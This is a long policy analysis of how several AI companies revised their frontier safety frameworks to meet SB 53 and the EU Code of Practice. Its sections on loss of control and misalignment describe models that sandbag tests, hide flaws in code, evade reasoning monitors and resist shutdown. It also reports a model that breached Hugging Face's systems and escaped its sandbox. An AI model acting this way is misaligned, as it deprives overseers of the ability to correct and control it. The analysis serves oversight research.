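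Nolan reported that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding, fine or settlement has become public since, so the first public test of SB 53 has left open how a court would interpret an unclear promise. The statute's good-faith defence would not obviously help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements and the company was accused of failing to follow its framework.

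### What changed in May 2026

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses both laws. It is the framework that California law requires the company to have, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller text. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The company's lawyers oversee updates to the new document, whereas the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework.

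| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Deployments that might reach a threshold, including significant agents used only inside OpenAI | Models covered by the two laws, mainly once OpenAI deploys them externally |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident |
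| Safeguards | A list for each threshold | One general rule for all tiers |
| Weaker safeguards at a competitor | OpenAI may lower its own, on three conditions | No such provision |
| Safety incidents | A process for security incidents | A plan for detecting, investigating and reporting AI safety incidents |
| Changes to the text | Yearly review | Yearly assessment; a changelog with reasons for material changes within 30 days |

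The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in several of these rows. OpenAI now has to follow an incident plan, which the old framework lacked, and it can't use a competitor's carelessness as a reason to lower the safeguards described in the new document. The new document also covers much smaller disasters.

The scope clause narrows this. OpenAI writes that the risk process applies to covered models "that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally". It limits the internal cases to the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and does not define which cases those are. SB 53 gives that risk only as an example of the catastrophic risks from a company's use of its own models. If an OpenAI employee used an unreleased model to help make a biological weapon, that would also be a catastrophic risk from internal use. But the model would not have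 circumvented oversight in the sense of the clause, so the public framework does not clearly cover this case.

OpenAI weakened its promises about outside experts. In the Preparedness Framework, it "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The practical difference is small, because OpenAI always decided for itself when testing was warranted, but the new wording does not commit it to arranging outside testing even when it decides that a model needs it.

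OpenAI also commits to deciding every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It need not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could matter a good deal because OpenAI releases models often, and a report could go without an update while millions of people still use the model.

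OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update to the framework, as SB 53 requires. The first entry might reasonably have covered the switch from the Preparedness Framework to the new document. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 until May, replacing it removed the disputed cybersecurity clause and the instruction to halt development from the document OpenAI designates under the law. The announcement gives a general reason for writing the new document but doesn't list what it leaves out. OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to justify because it kept the old framework in force and unchanged.

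That continuity increases OpenAI's legal risk. OpenAI states that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment, whereas Anthropic set its voluntary policy apart from its compliance document. A prosecutor would therefore have a stronger basis for enforcing a promise in the Preparedness Framework than one in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

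### The old thresholds without their safeguards

The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Tier 2 is the Preparedness Framework's High threshold for biology and chemistry, changed only by removing the quotation marks around "novice". Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold word for word, including the comparison with a new "CDC Class A biological agent". For cybersecurity, Tier 2 is the High definition with a new opening about substantial help to "small organizations", and Tier 3 differs from Critical by one added "the" and a hyphen.

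OpenAI added a new bottom tier, Tier 1, for models that offer little more than a search engine or give minor help to experts. It does not explain what this tier is for, although in 2025 it had removed its "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions.

The Frontier Governance Framework copies definitions from the Preparedness Framework but omits the column that told OpenAI what to do when a model met them. Reusing the definitions keeps the two documents consistent, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid running separate tests for its own policy and for regulators. The Preparedness Framework requires security controls and tested safeguards against misuse once a model reaches High in biology. For a model that reaches Tier 2, the new document requires "appropriate safety mitigations" and rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI may well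 outline the safeguards for each tier, as the Code requires, in the fuller text it gives the AI Office, but California has no fuller text to consult unless OpenAI redacted something.

The lower death toll in OpenAI's definition of harm also changes less than it appears to. The definition now covers an event that kills more than 50 people, but OpenAI still measures models against thresholds it wrote with thousands of casualties in mind. For example, a model might give a trained chemist minor help with an attack that kills 60 people in a crowded building. The attack would meet the new definition, but OpenAI places minor help to experts in Tier 1, where it expects the least risk.

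Neither document has separate tiers for nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation that much of the necessary information is classified and that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

### New tiers for loss of control

The most substantial addition is a set of tiers for loss of control. In the Preparedness Framework OpenAI had spread this risk over several research categories with no thresholds. Now it describes three levels:

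| Tier | What the model can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks reliably, though not at the level of expert humans; deceive people in narrow situations when strongly prompted to | Underperforms subtly on a test when instructed to |
| 2 | Match an expert on complex, sustained tasks, with some relative weaknesses; reliably evade detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Inserts hidden flaws in software that survive expert review |
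| 3 | Outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods; hide well enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control | Acquires resources and expands its capacity while people actively try to stop it |

OpenAI's tier definitions are more informative than xAI's references to tiers it never defines. They also combine a model's general ability with its ability to hide its reasoning, which is sensible because a capable model that people can monitor is less dangerous than one they can't. But a model might outperform every human expert and still be poor at hiding its reasoning, and OpenAI does not explain whether such a model would be in Tier 3, Tier 2 or neither.

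OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement. This exception is puzzling because none of the three tiers mentions self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework has a measurable Critical threshold for self-improvement, a fivefold acceleration compared with 2024, but OpenAI left that threshold out of the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

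The new tiers would have been useful in February because Tiers 2 and 3 now cover long-range autonomy, the ability that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, as sustained work without help. But the new framework has no counterpart to the disputed clause. OpenAI does not require particular safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches Tier 2 for cybersecurity, with or without autonomy. It would have to show only that the overall risk was acceptable, so critics could no longer call a missing safeguard a breach.

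### Manipulation comes back without a threshold

Thirteen months after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Code is the obvious cause. OpenAI defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

The section on tiers has a heading for harmful manipulation but lists no tiers under it, although OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is so new, even though it published a Critical threshold for this risk in 2023. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the other three risks but not for this one.

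OpenAI still argues, much as it did in 2025, that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, an audience and repetition, and a laboratory test of one persuasive conversation captures little of that. After release, OpenAI can see patterns across many accounts that no test would show.

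Monitoring alone doesn't settle whether to release a model, which is the decision most central to the Code. OpenAI has published no level of persuasive ability at which it would delay a release, even for a model far more persuasive than any before it. Unless the AI Office has an unpublished version of the framework with tiers for manipulation, the framework falls short of the Code, which makes no exception for risks that are hard to measure.

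### Critical models in development

The new document contains only a weak version of the duty to protect Critical models before release. OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk is acceptable, it may approve a model "for continued development and internal use (where applicable)". This implies that OpenAI might otherwise withhold approval, but the document rules out only deployment for a model with unacceptable risk. It does not require OpenAI to halt development, and its scope clause mostly covers models that OpenAI has already deployed.

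Ten weeks after publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had to apply a stricter rule from its older Preparedness Framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

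OpenAI was already tightening security because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, describes the measures. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It had also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

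OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser, escaped its sandbox and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it now judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

These precautions were expensive, and the compliance document did not clearly require any of them. Still, OpenAI did less than "halt further development" suggests. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and some work on Astra never stopped. The instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so the company could argue that its new controls met that standard and that it could continue wherever they were in place. It could also point out that on 7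 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical. That second argument is hard to reconcile with its usual practice. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI gives as an example of its caution that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI published a detailed standard for High models but never published a comparable one for Critical models. It had expected to update the framework before reaching this point but had not done so.

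### No new version of either document

OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was in progress. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it was still "working on a framework" to codify this.

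No replacement seems to have appeared by 10 November. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version of either framework. The promised clarification of the cybersecurity clause was therefore still outstanding nine months after the dispute, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was nearly 19 months old. OpenAI promised to review that framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it, so leaving the text unchanged does not by itself break the promise.

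The Frontier Governance Framework seems not to have changed either. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policy pages, had recorded only formatting edits to the framework's web page by 10 September, though the framework itself is a separate file. OpenAI also appears not to have published a changelog, which is consistent with it having made no material update.

Astra is already in the top tier of the public framework, because Tier 3 for cybersecurity has practically the same wording as the Critical threshold. The Code requires at least one tier above any that a model has reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth tier.

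## Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has a single public framework, so it has no second document for promises it would rather not make under SB 53. The list of Frontier Safety Framework versions on its website includes no separate text for California or the EU. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI tentatively welcomes the use of a single framework, having argued earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to split theirs.

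The baseline is version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025. Google issued version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the Code's obligations began and one week before Newsom signed SB 53. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026, almost exactly midway between the start of SB 53 and the start of EU enforcement.

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one, Google generally has to approve a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

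| | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | One exploratory threshold | Same threshold |
| CBRN weapons | Helps a low-resourced actor cause a "mass casualty event" | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Same, plus a lower "tracked" level |
| Cyberattacks | Cuts the cost of major attacks about tenfold, or automates attacks on weakly defended organisations | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Same |
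| Faster AI research | Progress well above 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x" | Progress well above "historical rates" | Same |
| When a safety case is due | Before unrestricted public release | Before any external release and, for the AI research thresholds, large-scale internal use | Before any external release and, for the AI research thresholds, "high-risk" internal use |
| If safeguards are not good enough | Google may put deployment or development on hold | No mention of a hold | No mention of a hold |
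| Who decides | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" | Same, plus a paragraph on governance |
| Yearly duty | None | Update the framework | Review the framework |

### Manipulation and misalignment in version 3.0

A model reaches Google's new manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google chooses the contexts but does not list them, so outsiders can't tell whether elections or conversations about personal savings count. Google calls the threshold exploratory, but a model that reaches it needs a safety case before release. OpenAI's compliance document names the same risk but sets no tier for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about eleven pages to assessing the model against Google's threshold.

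Google's treatment of misalignment is harder to judge because its announcement and its framework differ. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the danger that a model might stop people from switching it off. That idea comes from the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google now addressed models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The Code defines loss of control with the same three verbs. The framework never mentions shutdown, and its section on misalignment became weaker.

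In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called the company's approach to the risk of a model undermining human control "industry leading". Version 2.0 of the framework set two levels for this risk. At the first, a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would undermine human control. At the second, monitoring the model's written reasoning is no longer enough. Google wrote that developers should make a safety case that would hold "even if the model were trying" to undermine control, and should test their monitoring against simulated misbehaviour.

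Version 3.0 kept both levels but labelled the section "illustrative only". It changed the description of monitoring from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation" and removed the passage on safety cases and testing from the section.

Google partly made up for this by changing how it handles a model's ability to speed up AI research. It had treated that ability as a misuse problem, in which someone might steal the model and build a more dangerous one. In version 3.0, Google also considers what the model might do unprompted, and requires a safety case before large-scale internal use. Under version 2.0, Google had to approve a safety case only before general release, so a Gemini model that could automate AI research might have run throughout the company without one. Closing that gap is the most valuable change in version 3.0, and it also fits SB 53's provision on internal use.

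### The rule for accepting risk

Version 3.0 of Google's framework has a section on risk acceptance criteria, a term the Code also uses. A model below every threshold is acceptable. A model that has reached a misuse threshold is acceptable "if, for example," safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level and the weights are secure enough. In version 3.1, Google deleted "for example," which had left room for other, unstated routes to approval.

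Both versions allow Google to take competitors' products into account. Suppose a new Gemini model can help a small group make a chemical weapon, and determined users sometimes get past its safeguards. If another company already offers an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. This may be true of any one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Google attaches no conditions to this allowance, unlike OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework contains a similar one.

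Google removed a broad escape clause, the warning in version 2.0 that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. But it made a narrower one easier to use. Version 2.0 let Google apply weaker security to a model no more capable than others already widely available, provided those others had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 requires only that the other models have weaker security.

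### What Google dropped

Google's earlier provision for a hold was weak, since it said only that the company's response "may involve" one. Version 3.0 still blocks external release until Google has approved the safety case, so losing the provision mainly affects development. The remaining condition on further development is security, and Google explicitly says that safeguards against misuse are not required at that stage.

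The removal of numbers matters more. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Under version 2.0, a reader could have asked whether progress had doubled, although Google gave that figure only as an example. The framework now gives no figure, so Google decides what counts as substantial.

Google removed the threshold for automated attacks on weakly defended organisations. A model that could run ransomware attacks on small clinics from start to finish would probably have reached it. Under version 3.0, such a model reaches a threshold only if the extra harm is severe, a word Google doesn't define. Google says it "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that need the most rigorous handling. That is a fair aim for a framework about catastrophes, but Google had justified the old threshold on the grounds that automation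 could let attackers mount such attacks at scale.

Google also stopped naming the bodies responsible for decisions. Version 2.0, written before SB 53 existed, named three, including an AGI Safety Council that was to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. That version was therefore more informative about internal governance than the later text.

### Whether Google mentioned the laws

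Flynn and colleagues attribute version 3.0 to work with experts in industry, academia and government, to lessons from using the earlier versions, and to evolving best practice. They mention neither law.

The framework's wording suggests that the Code influenced it. Google replaced "powerful capabilities" with the AI Act's term, "high-impact capabilities". Much as the Code requires, it also promised to update the framework every year, or sooner if it had reasonable grounds to think that the framework was inadequate or that the company was not following it. That clause contains the document's only use of the EU term "systemic risk".

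Version 3.1 removed even that phrase. It refers to SB 53 only in a footnote listing other companies' frameworks, where the web address of Anthropic's compliance announcement includes the law's name. But several additions closely match the statute. Google now protects weights against "unauthorized modification" as well as theft, mentions how it responds to incidents, and explains when it considers a model substantially modified. At the start of 2026, its framework contained almost nothing about incidents or governance, two of SB 53's ten items.

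The new governance section is only three sentences long. Google says responsibilities are "clearly defined" but does not say who holds them. The GovAI commentary objects that readers can't tell who could block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Earlier warnings and looser reassessment in version 3.1

The main addition in version 3.1 is a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". The first of the two Tracked Capability Levels, for CBRN weapons, differs from the critical level mainly in the scale of harm, and Google does not explain how it distinguishes significant from severe harm. Google may have added the new kind of threshold partly because of SB 53, since it may regard "severe" harm as much worse than the statute's casualty threshold.

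The other tracked level is almost word for word the old first level for misalignment, but it is no longer illustrative. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk that the model is misaligned, and if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, further safeguards "will be applied". This is clearly stricter than version 3.0.

The result is less impressive when compared with version 2.0. Google removed the second misalignment level, at which monitoring a model's reasoning is no longer enough, without mentioning this in its change log. Google can also now accept a model at the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, whereas version 2.0 called for safeguards that would work even if the model had them. Evidence about a model's tendencies is useful, but a model stealthy enough to reach this level might be able to hide them during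 tests.

Google raised its recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds from level 2 on RAND's scale to "2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, whom the Code's security goal has to cover. But Google barely changed its justifications. For CBRN weapons, it still argues, as it did for the lower level, that the people most likely to benefit from the model are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. The Code is therefore a more likely reason for the increase than a new view of the threat.

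Google recommends this level of security to the whole industry, but it can accept a model with weaker security if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what competitors apply to similar models. The GovAI commentary's description of this as a commitment to a higher standard is therefore too generous.

Three smaller edits loosen the framework:

- In version 3.0, a new version of a model needed a further risk assessment if its capabilities had materially increased. Now Google must also believe that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable. A large improvement in programming, say, no longer triggers the full assessment unless Google already suspects that it matters.
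- When a model sets off an early warning but Google considers it still far from the critical level, the response may now include changing the point at which the warning goes off. Version 3.0 suggested additional testing instead.
- Google must review the framework every year but no longer has to update it.

The rule now covers "high-risk" rather than "large scale" internal use, so it applies to a small team using a model to build Google's security systems but may not apply to widespread use for routine office work.

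None of these four changes appears in the change log, whose six entries mostly record what Google added. On its website, Google gives one reason for the tracked levels, which is to spot less extreme risks sooner. California could reasonably ask whether Google has justified the new test for reassessing models, as SB 53 requires if the change is material.

In at least one respect, Google does more in practice than its framework requires. Version 3.1 says only that Google may involve outside parties where appropriate, but the Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on independent external testing for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The report also has a chapter headed "Loss of Control", the Code's name for a risk that the framework calls misalignment. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous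 AI* (Rijo, 2026).

### Microsoft writes the laws into its scope

Microsoft was more open about the laws. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) came out in February, the month after SB 53 took effect and a year after the first version, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). In the 2026 version, Microsoft promises to screen any model covered by frontier rules in laws such as the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which had not yet taken effect. OpenAI later used the same title for its compliance document.

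| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models screened | Those that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities, and any trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier laws, and those that Microsoft fine-tunes with over a third of the original computing power |
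| Full capability assessment | Repeated at least every six months | Repeated after material changes to a model's risk profile |
| Outside evaluators | Involved "as appropriate" | Engaged in ways suited to the model's risk; experts independent of the development team decide |
| Serious incidents | Channels for reporting concerns | Adds investigations, reports to regulators and reviews afterwards |
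| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Used "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| A risk Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce | Pause development and deployment | Same |

The two new risks complete the Code's list of four, and Microsoft defines both in nearly the Code's words.

The new scope clause covers some models that Microsoft's old computing-power trigger missed, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that level. But the old clause also covered any model that Microsoft expected to be unusually capable, however little computing power it took to train. Such models become more likely as training becomes more efficient, and some could fall below every legal threshold. The new clause also ties the framework to the law, so if lawmakers raised their thresholds, Microsoft would have to screen fewer models even if it left the framework unchanged.

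Microsoft dropped its six-monthly full assessment, which is the clearest loosening. It tests models in two stages, first screening them with general benchmarks for skills such as reasoning and software engineering, then assessing any model with frontier capabilities more deeply for the tracked risks. The screening still takes place every six months. But a model can become more dangerous while its own risk profile seems unchanged, for instance when attackers discover a better way to use it. Under the old schedule, Microsoft would have had to reassess the model anyway.

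Microsoft's safety framework still says that if the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until safeguards improve. Microsoft repeats this commitment in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its answers to a voluntary international questionnaire. Google had said only that it might pause, and then deleted the sentence. Microsoft still judges for itself when a risk is unmanageable, but it kept this firm rule in the same document that names the laws. Fear of SB 53's penalties therefore did not make every company remove such rules.

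### Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and Cohere

Amazon appears to have published no new version of its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* since February 2025, although it called the framework a living document that would change as models and the science of testing them developed. Amazon links to the February 2025 file in its answers to the international questionnaire.

An unchanged text does not by itself breach SB 53. Amazon's framework already addressed several of the statute's ten items before the law existed:

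- It covers thresholds and safeguards (items 2 and 3) through the processes by which Amazon identifies, assesses and manages severe risks, using what it calls Critical Capability Thresholds.
- It covers part of item 6 by naming two reasons for an update, which are changes in what models can do and advances in safety evaluation.
- It addresses the security of models (item 7) in an appendix on Amazon's security practices.

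On third-party assessment (item 5), Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* answers mention using independent experts "where appropriate", but SB 53 requires developers to describe such use in the safety framework itself.

The old text fits the Code less well, since METR's list of the risks it covers does not include harmful manipulation. The AI Office may have a fuller version.

Neither Nvidia nor Cohere is known to have revised its framework for either law. Mistral has no known public framework against which to compare changes.

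## Meta: revisions by a developer that refused to sign the Code

Meta, which makes the Llama and Muse models, is a useful comparison because only one of the two sets of rules fully applies to it. SB 53 covers Meta if it has begun training a model above the compute threshold, which a company of its size almost certainly has. But Meta refused to sign the Code, so it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

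Meta said it refused to sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second reason has some basis, since the Act itself does not require a safety framework. Meta was not against frameworks as such, though. It had published one in February 2025, and it dated a new version four days before announcing its refusal that July.

### Six disasters and a rule to stop

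Most developers start from what a model can do, but Meta (2025) started its Frontier AI Framework from six outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it described "threat scenarios", or ways the outcome could come about, and listed the abilities a model would need to contribute. One outcome is the spread of known weapons to people with little skill. In the matching scenario, a small group of such people manages complex laboratory work, and one of the listed abilities is explaining technical material to a non-expert.

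An outcome qualified only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta then sorted models into three levels:

- A moderate model gives no significant help with any scenario, and Meta can release it.
- A high model gives significant help, and Meta will not release it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- A critical model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without it, and safeguards cannot fix this in the planned deployment. Meta will stop developing it.

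Stelling and colleagues called this "highly commendable", because Meta was the only company they assessed that had both a clear commitment to pause development and a clear process for deciding when. Others doubted that the rule would ever apply. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that "uniquely" was unclear. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, pointed out that Meta could avoid the critical level by planning a narrower deployment, or by citing safeguards heavy enough to make the model much less useful.

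Meta's process also let it end a pause by rewriting the framework. When a model seemed to pose a critical risk, Meta would pause development and look for remaining barriers between the scenario and the disaster. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test again, and the model's risk rating could then drop to high. Looking for further barriers is reasonable, since a model that makes one step possible may still leave a terrorist unable to complete the next.

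### What changed in July 2025

The Future of Life Institute dates version 1.1 to 14 July 2025. The revision seems to have changed very little. The stop rule that METR quoted from the February text and the six outcomes that the forum post listed are the same in version 1.1. Meta still called the document its "first iteration", put it at the same web address as the old one, and later left it out of its change log.

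Zhu found what may have been the one substantive edit, an unnumbered change in which models the framework covered. Version 1.1 contains two conflicting definitions. In the introduction, the framework applies to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but in the glossary it applies only to models that "exceed" them. Perhaps Meta widened one definition and forgot the other. The difference matters for a company trying to catch up with its competitors, because under the glossary's wording, a Meta model that only matched the most advanced ones would not be covered.

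### The first fourteen weeks of SB 53

Version 1.1 was almost certainly Meta's framework under SB 53 from 1 January until 7 April 2026. METR still listed the Frontier AI Framework in December 2025, and Meta still linked to it from its announcement page on 20 March. There is no sign of a separate compliance document.

The old text was a poor fit for SB 53. It had no process for safety incidents (item 8 of the law's ten). It mentioned internal deployment only as one of the release plans that a risk assessment should consider, and it did not address models that evade oversight (item 10). An unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Meta expected to update the framework but set no date for a review. Meta appears to have added no sentences for SB 53 before the deadline, while xAI added seven.

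### A lower bar for calling a model dangerous

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April and announced the new one the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Version 2 has a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and changes most of the old rules.

| | Version 1.1 (July 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models (or only those that exceed them) | Those likely to beat Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones in a covered risk area; those at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous; any trained with at least 10^26 operations |
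| High level | Significant help with a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| Response to high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical level | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards cannot fix this | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Response to critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
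| What counts as a new danger | Something impossible with existing tools | Something impossible with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI" |
| Review | No fixed interval | At least every twelve months |

The change in what counts as a new danger closes a serious loophole, though Meta left it out of its change log. Suppose a competitor's model can already help a novice make a known toxin, and Meta builds one that is equally helpful. Under version 1.1, Meta could compare its model with a world in which the competitor's already existed, find little extra help, and release the weights. Under version 2, Meta has to compare it with a world that has no such AI, so the same model would probably count as high risk. Meta hasn't removed the old comparison entirely, because the new glossary says the control group in an experiment on human volunteers may still use "existing AI models".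 Google's framework still lets the company take competitors' products into account.

Meta also added numerical thresholds for hacking, which version 1.1 lacked. A model that solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, stays at moderate. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high and will not deploy it in the planned way until harder tests are complete. To be confirmed as high, the model must, for instance, break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

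Version 2 made the cyber outcomes broader in one respect and narrower in another. The old text described an attack on a fully patched network that followed best practice, which the forum post described as a very high bar. Version 2 covers attacks on targets with defences typical of their kind, so an attack on an ordinary hospital could now count. But the attack must also cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and Meta gives no figure for either.

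Meta's figures for biology are surprisingly lenient. Its example criteria for accepting risk require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of questions on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. A model could fail on 20% of direct questions and 60% of jailbreak attempts and still meet these criteria. xAI's old limit was failure on 5% of restricted questions, though on a different test. A 40% success rate against jailbreaks seems too low to be the "strong additional evidence" of robust safeguards that Meta elsewhere promises to have before releasing a high-risk model.

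### Whether Meta still has to stop

Meta changed its response to critical risk from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations", but the rules differ less than these labels suggest. The old rule applied only if Meta could not reduce the risk, and it ended when Meta had "identified" adequate safeguards. Version 2 allows development of a critical model to continue only if Meta has finished its risk assessment and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate, which on paper is a harder condition to meet. Meta also removed the procedure for downgrading a critical model by adding new scenarios, and the critical level now covers dangers that arise during development.

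Meta says securing a critical model would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development" because a working team needs access to it. Taken literally, this means Meta would have to stop active work on a critical model to secure it.

The revision made Meta's commitment less clear. Under the earlier wording, "stop development", an employee or a prosecutor could ask whether Meta had stopped. Now they would have to ask whether Meta has validated its safeguards well enough, and Meta decides that. The summary table in version 2 states the condition more loosely than the text, allowing development if risks are "within acceptable levels", and a company that wanted to continue would presumably cite the table.

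### Loss of control

Loss of control is the main new risk in version 2. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" an AI system. The Code's definition includes three of those four verbs.

The risk from an uncontrolled model did not fit Meta's method, because nobody can list in advance the disasters such a model might cause. Meta therefore looked at the controls that would have to fail first. It chose the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor the model in use. Meta assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow if either failed.

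Testing has two stages. A model moves to the second if it can do one of the following:

- consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more;
- deliberately change its performance on a safety test when testers try to bring this out;
- carry out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given without doing much worse at either.

In the second stage, Meta tests whether the model can do the research of a senior Meta engineer, or can recognise a test or monitoring system and get around it undetected. If Meta can't rule out that a model is evading detection, it treats the model as having the ability. In February, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction on automated research.

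Meta also gives example limits for a model's tendencies, including a score of at least 40% on the honesty test MASK. If the score is the share of questions on which a model does not lie, the limit would let a model lie on up to 60% of them, more than xAI's old limit allowed.

Radiological and nuclear weapons appear in version 2 only as "emerging" risks that Meta will study, along with machines such as drone swarms. Meta sets no thresholds for either kind of weapon, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

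### Open weights and security

Meta's position on publishing its models' weights changed between the two documents. Meta called open-sourcing AI "not optional" when it launched the first framework in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), and in version 1.1 it still intended "to continue to openly release models". By 30 July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source", as the Future of Life Institute noted. Version 2 lists open release as one of five kinds of deployment and omits the stated intention to continue it.

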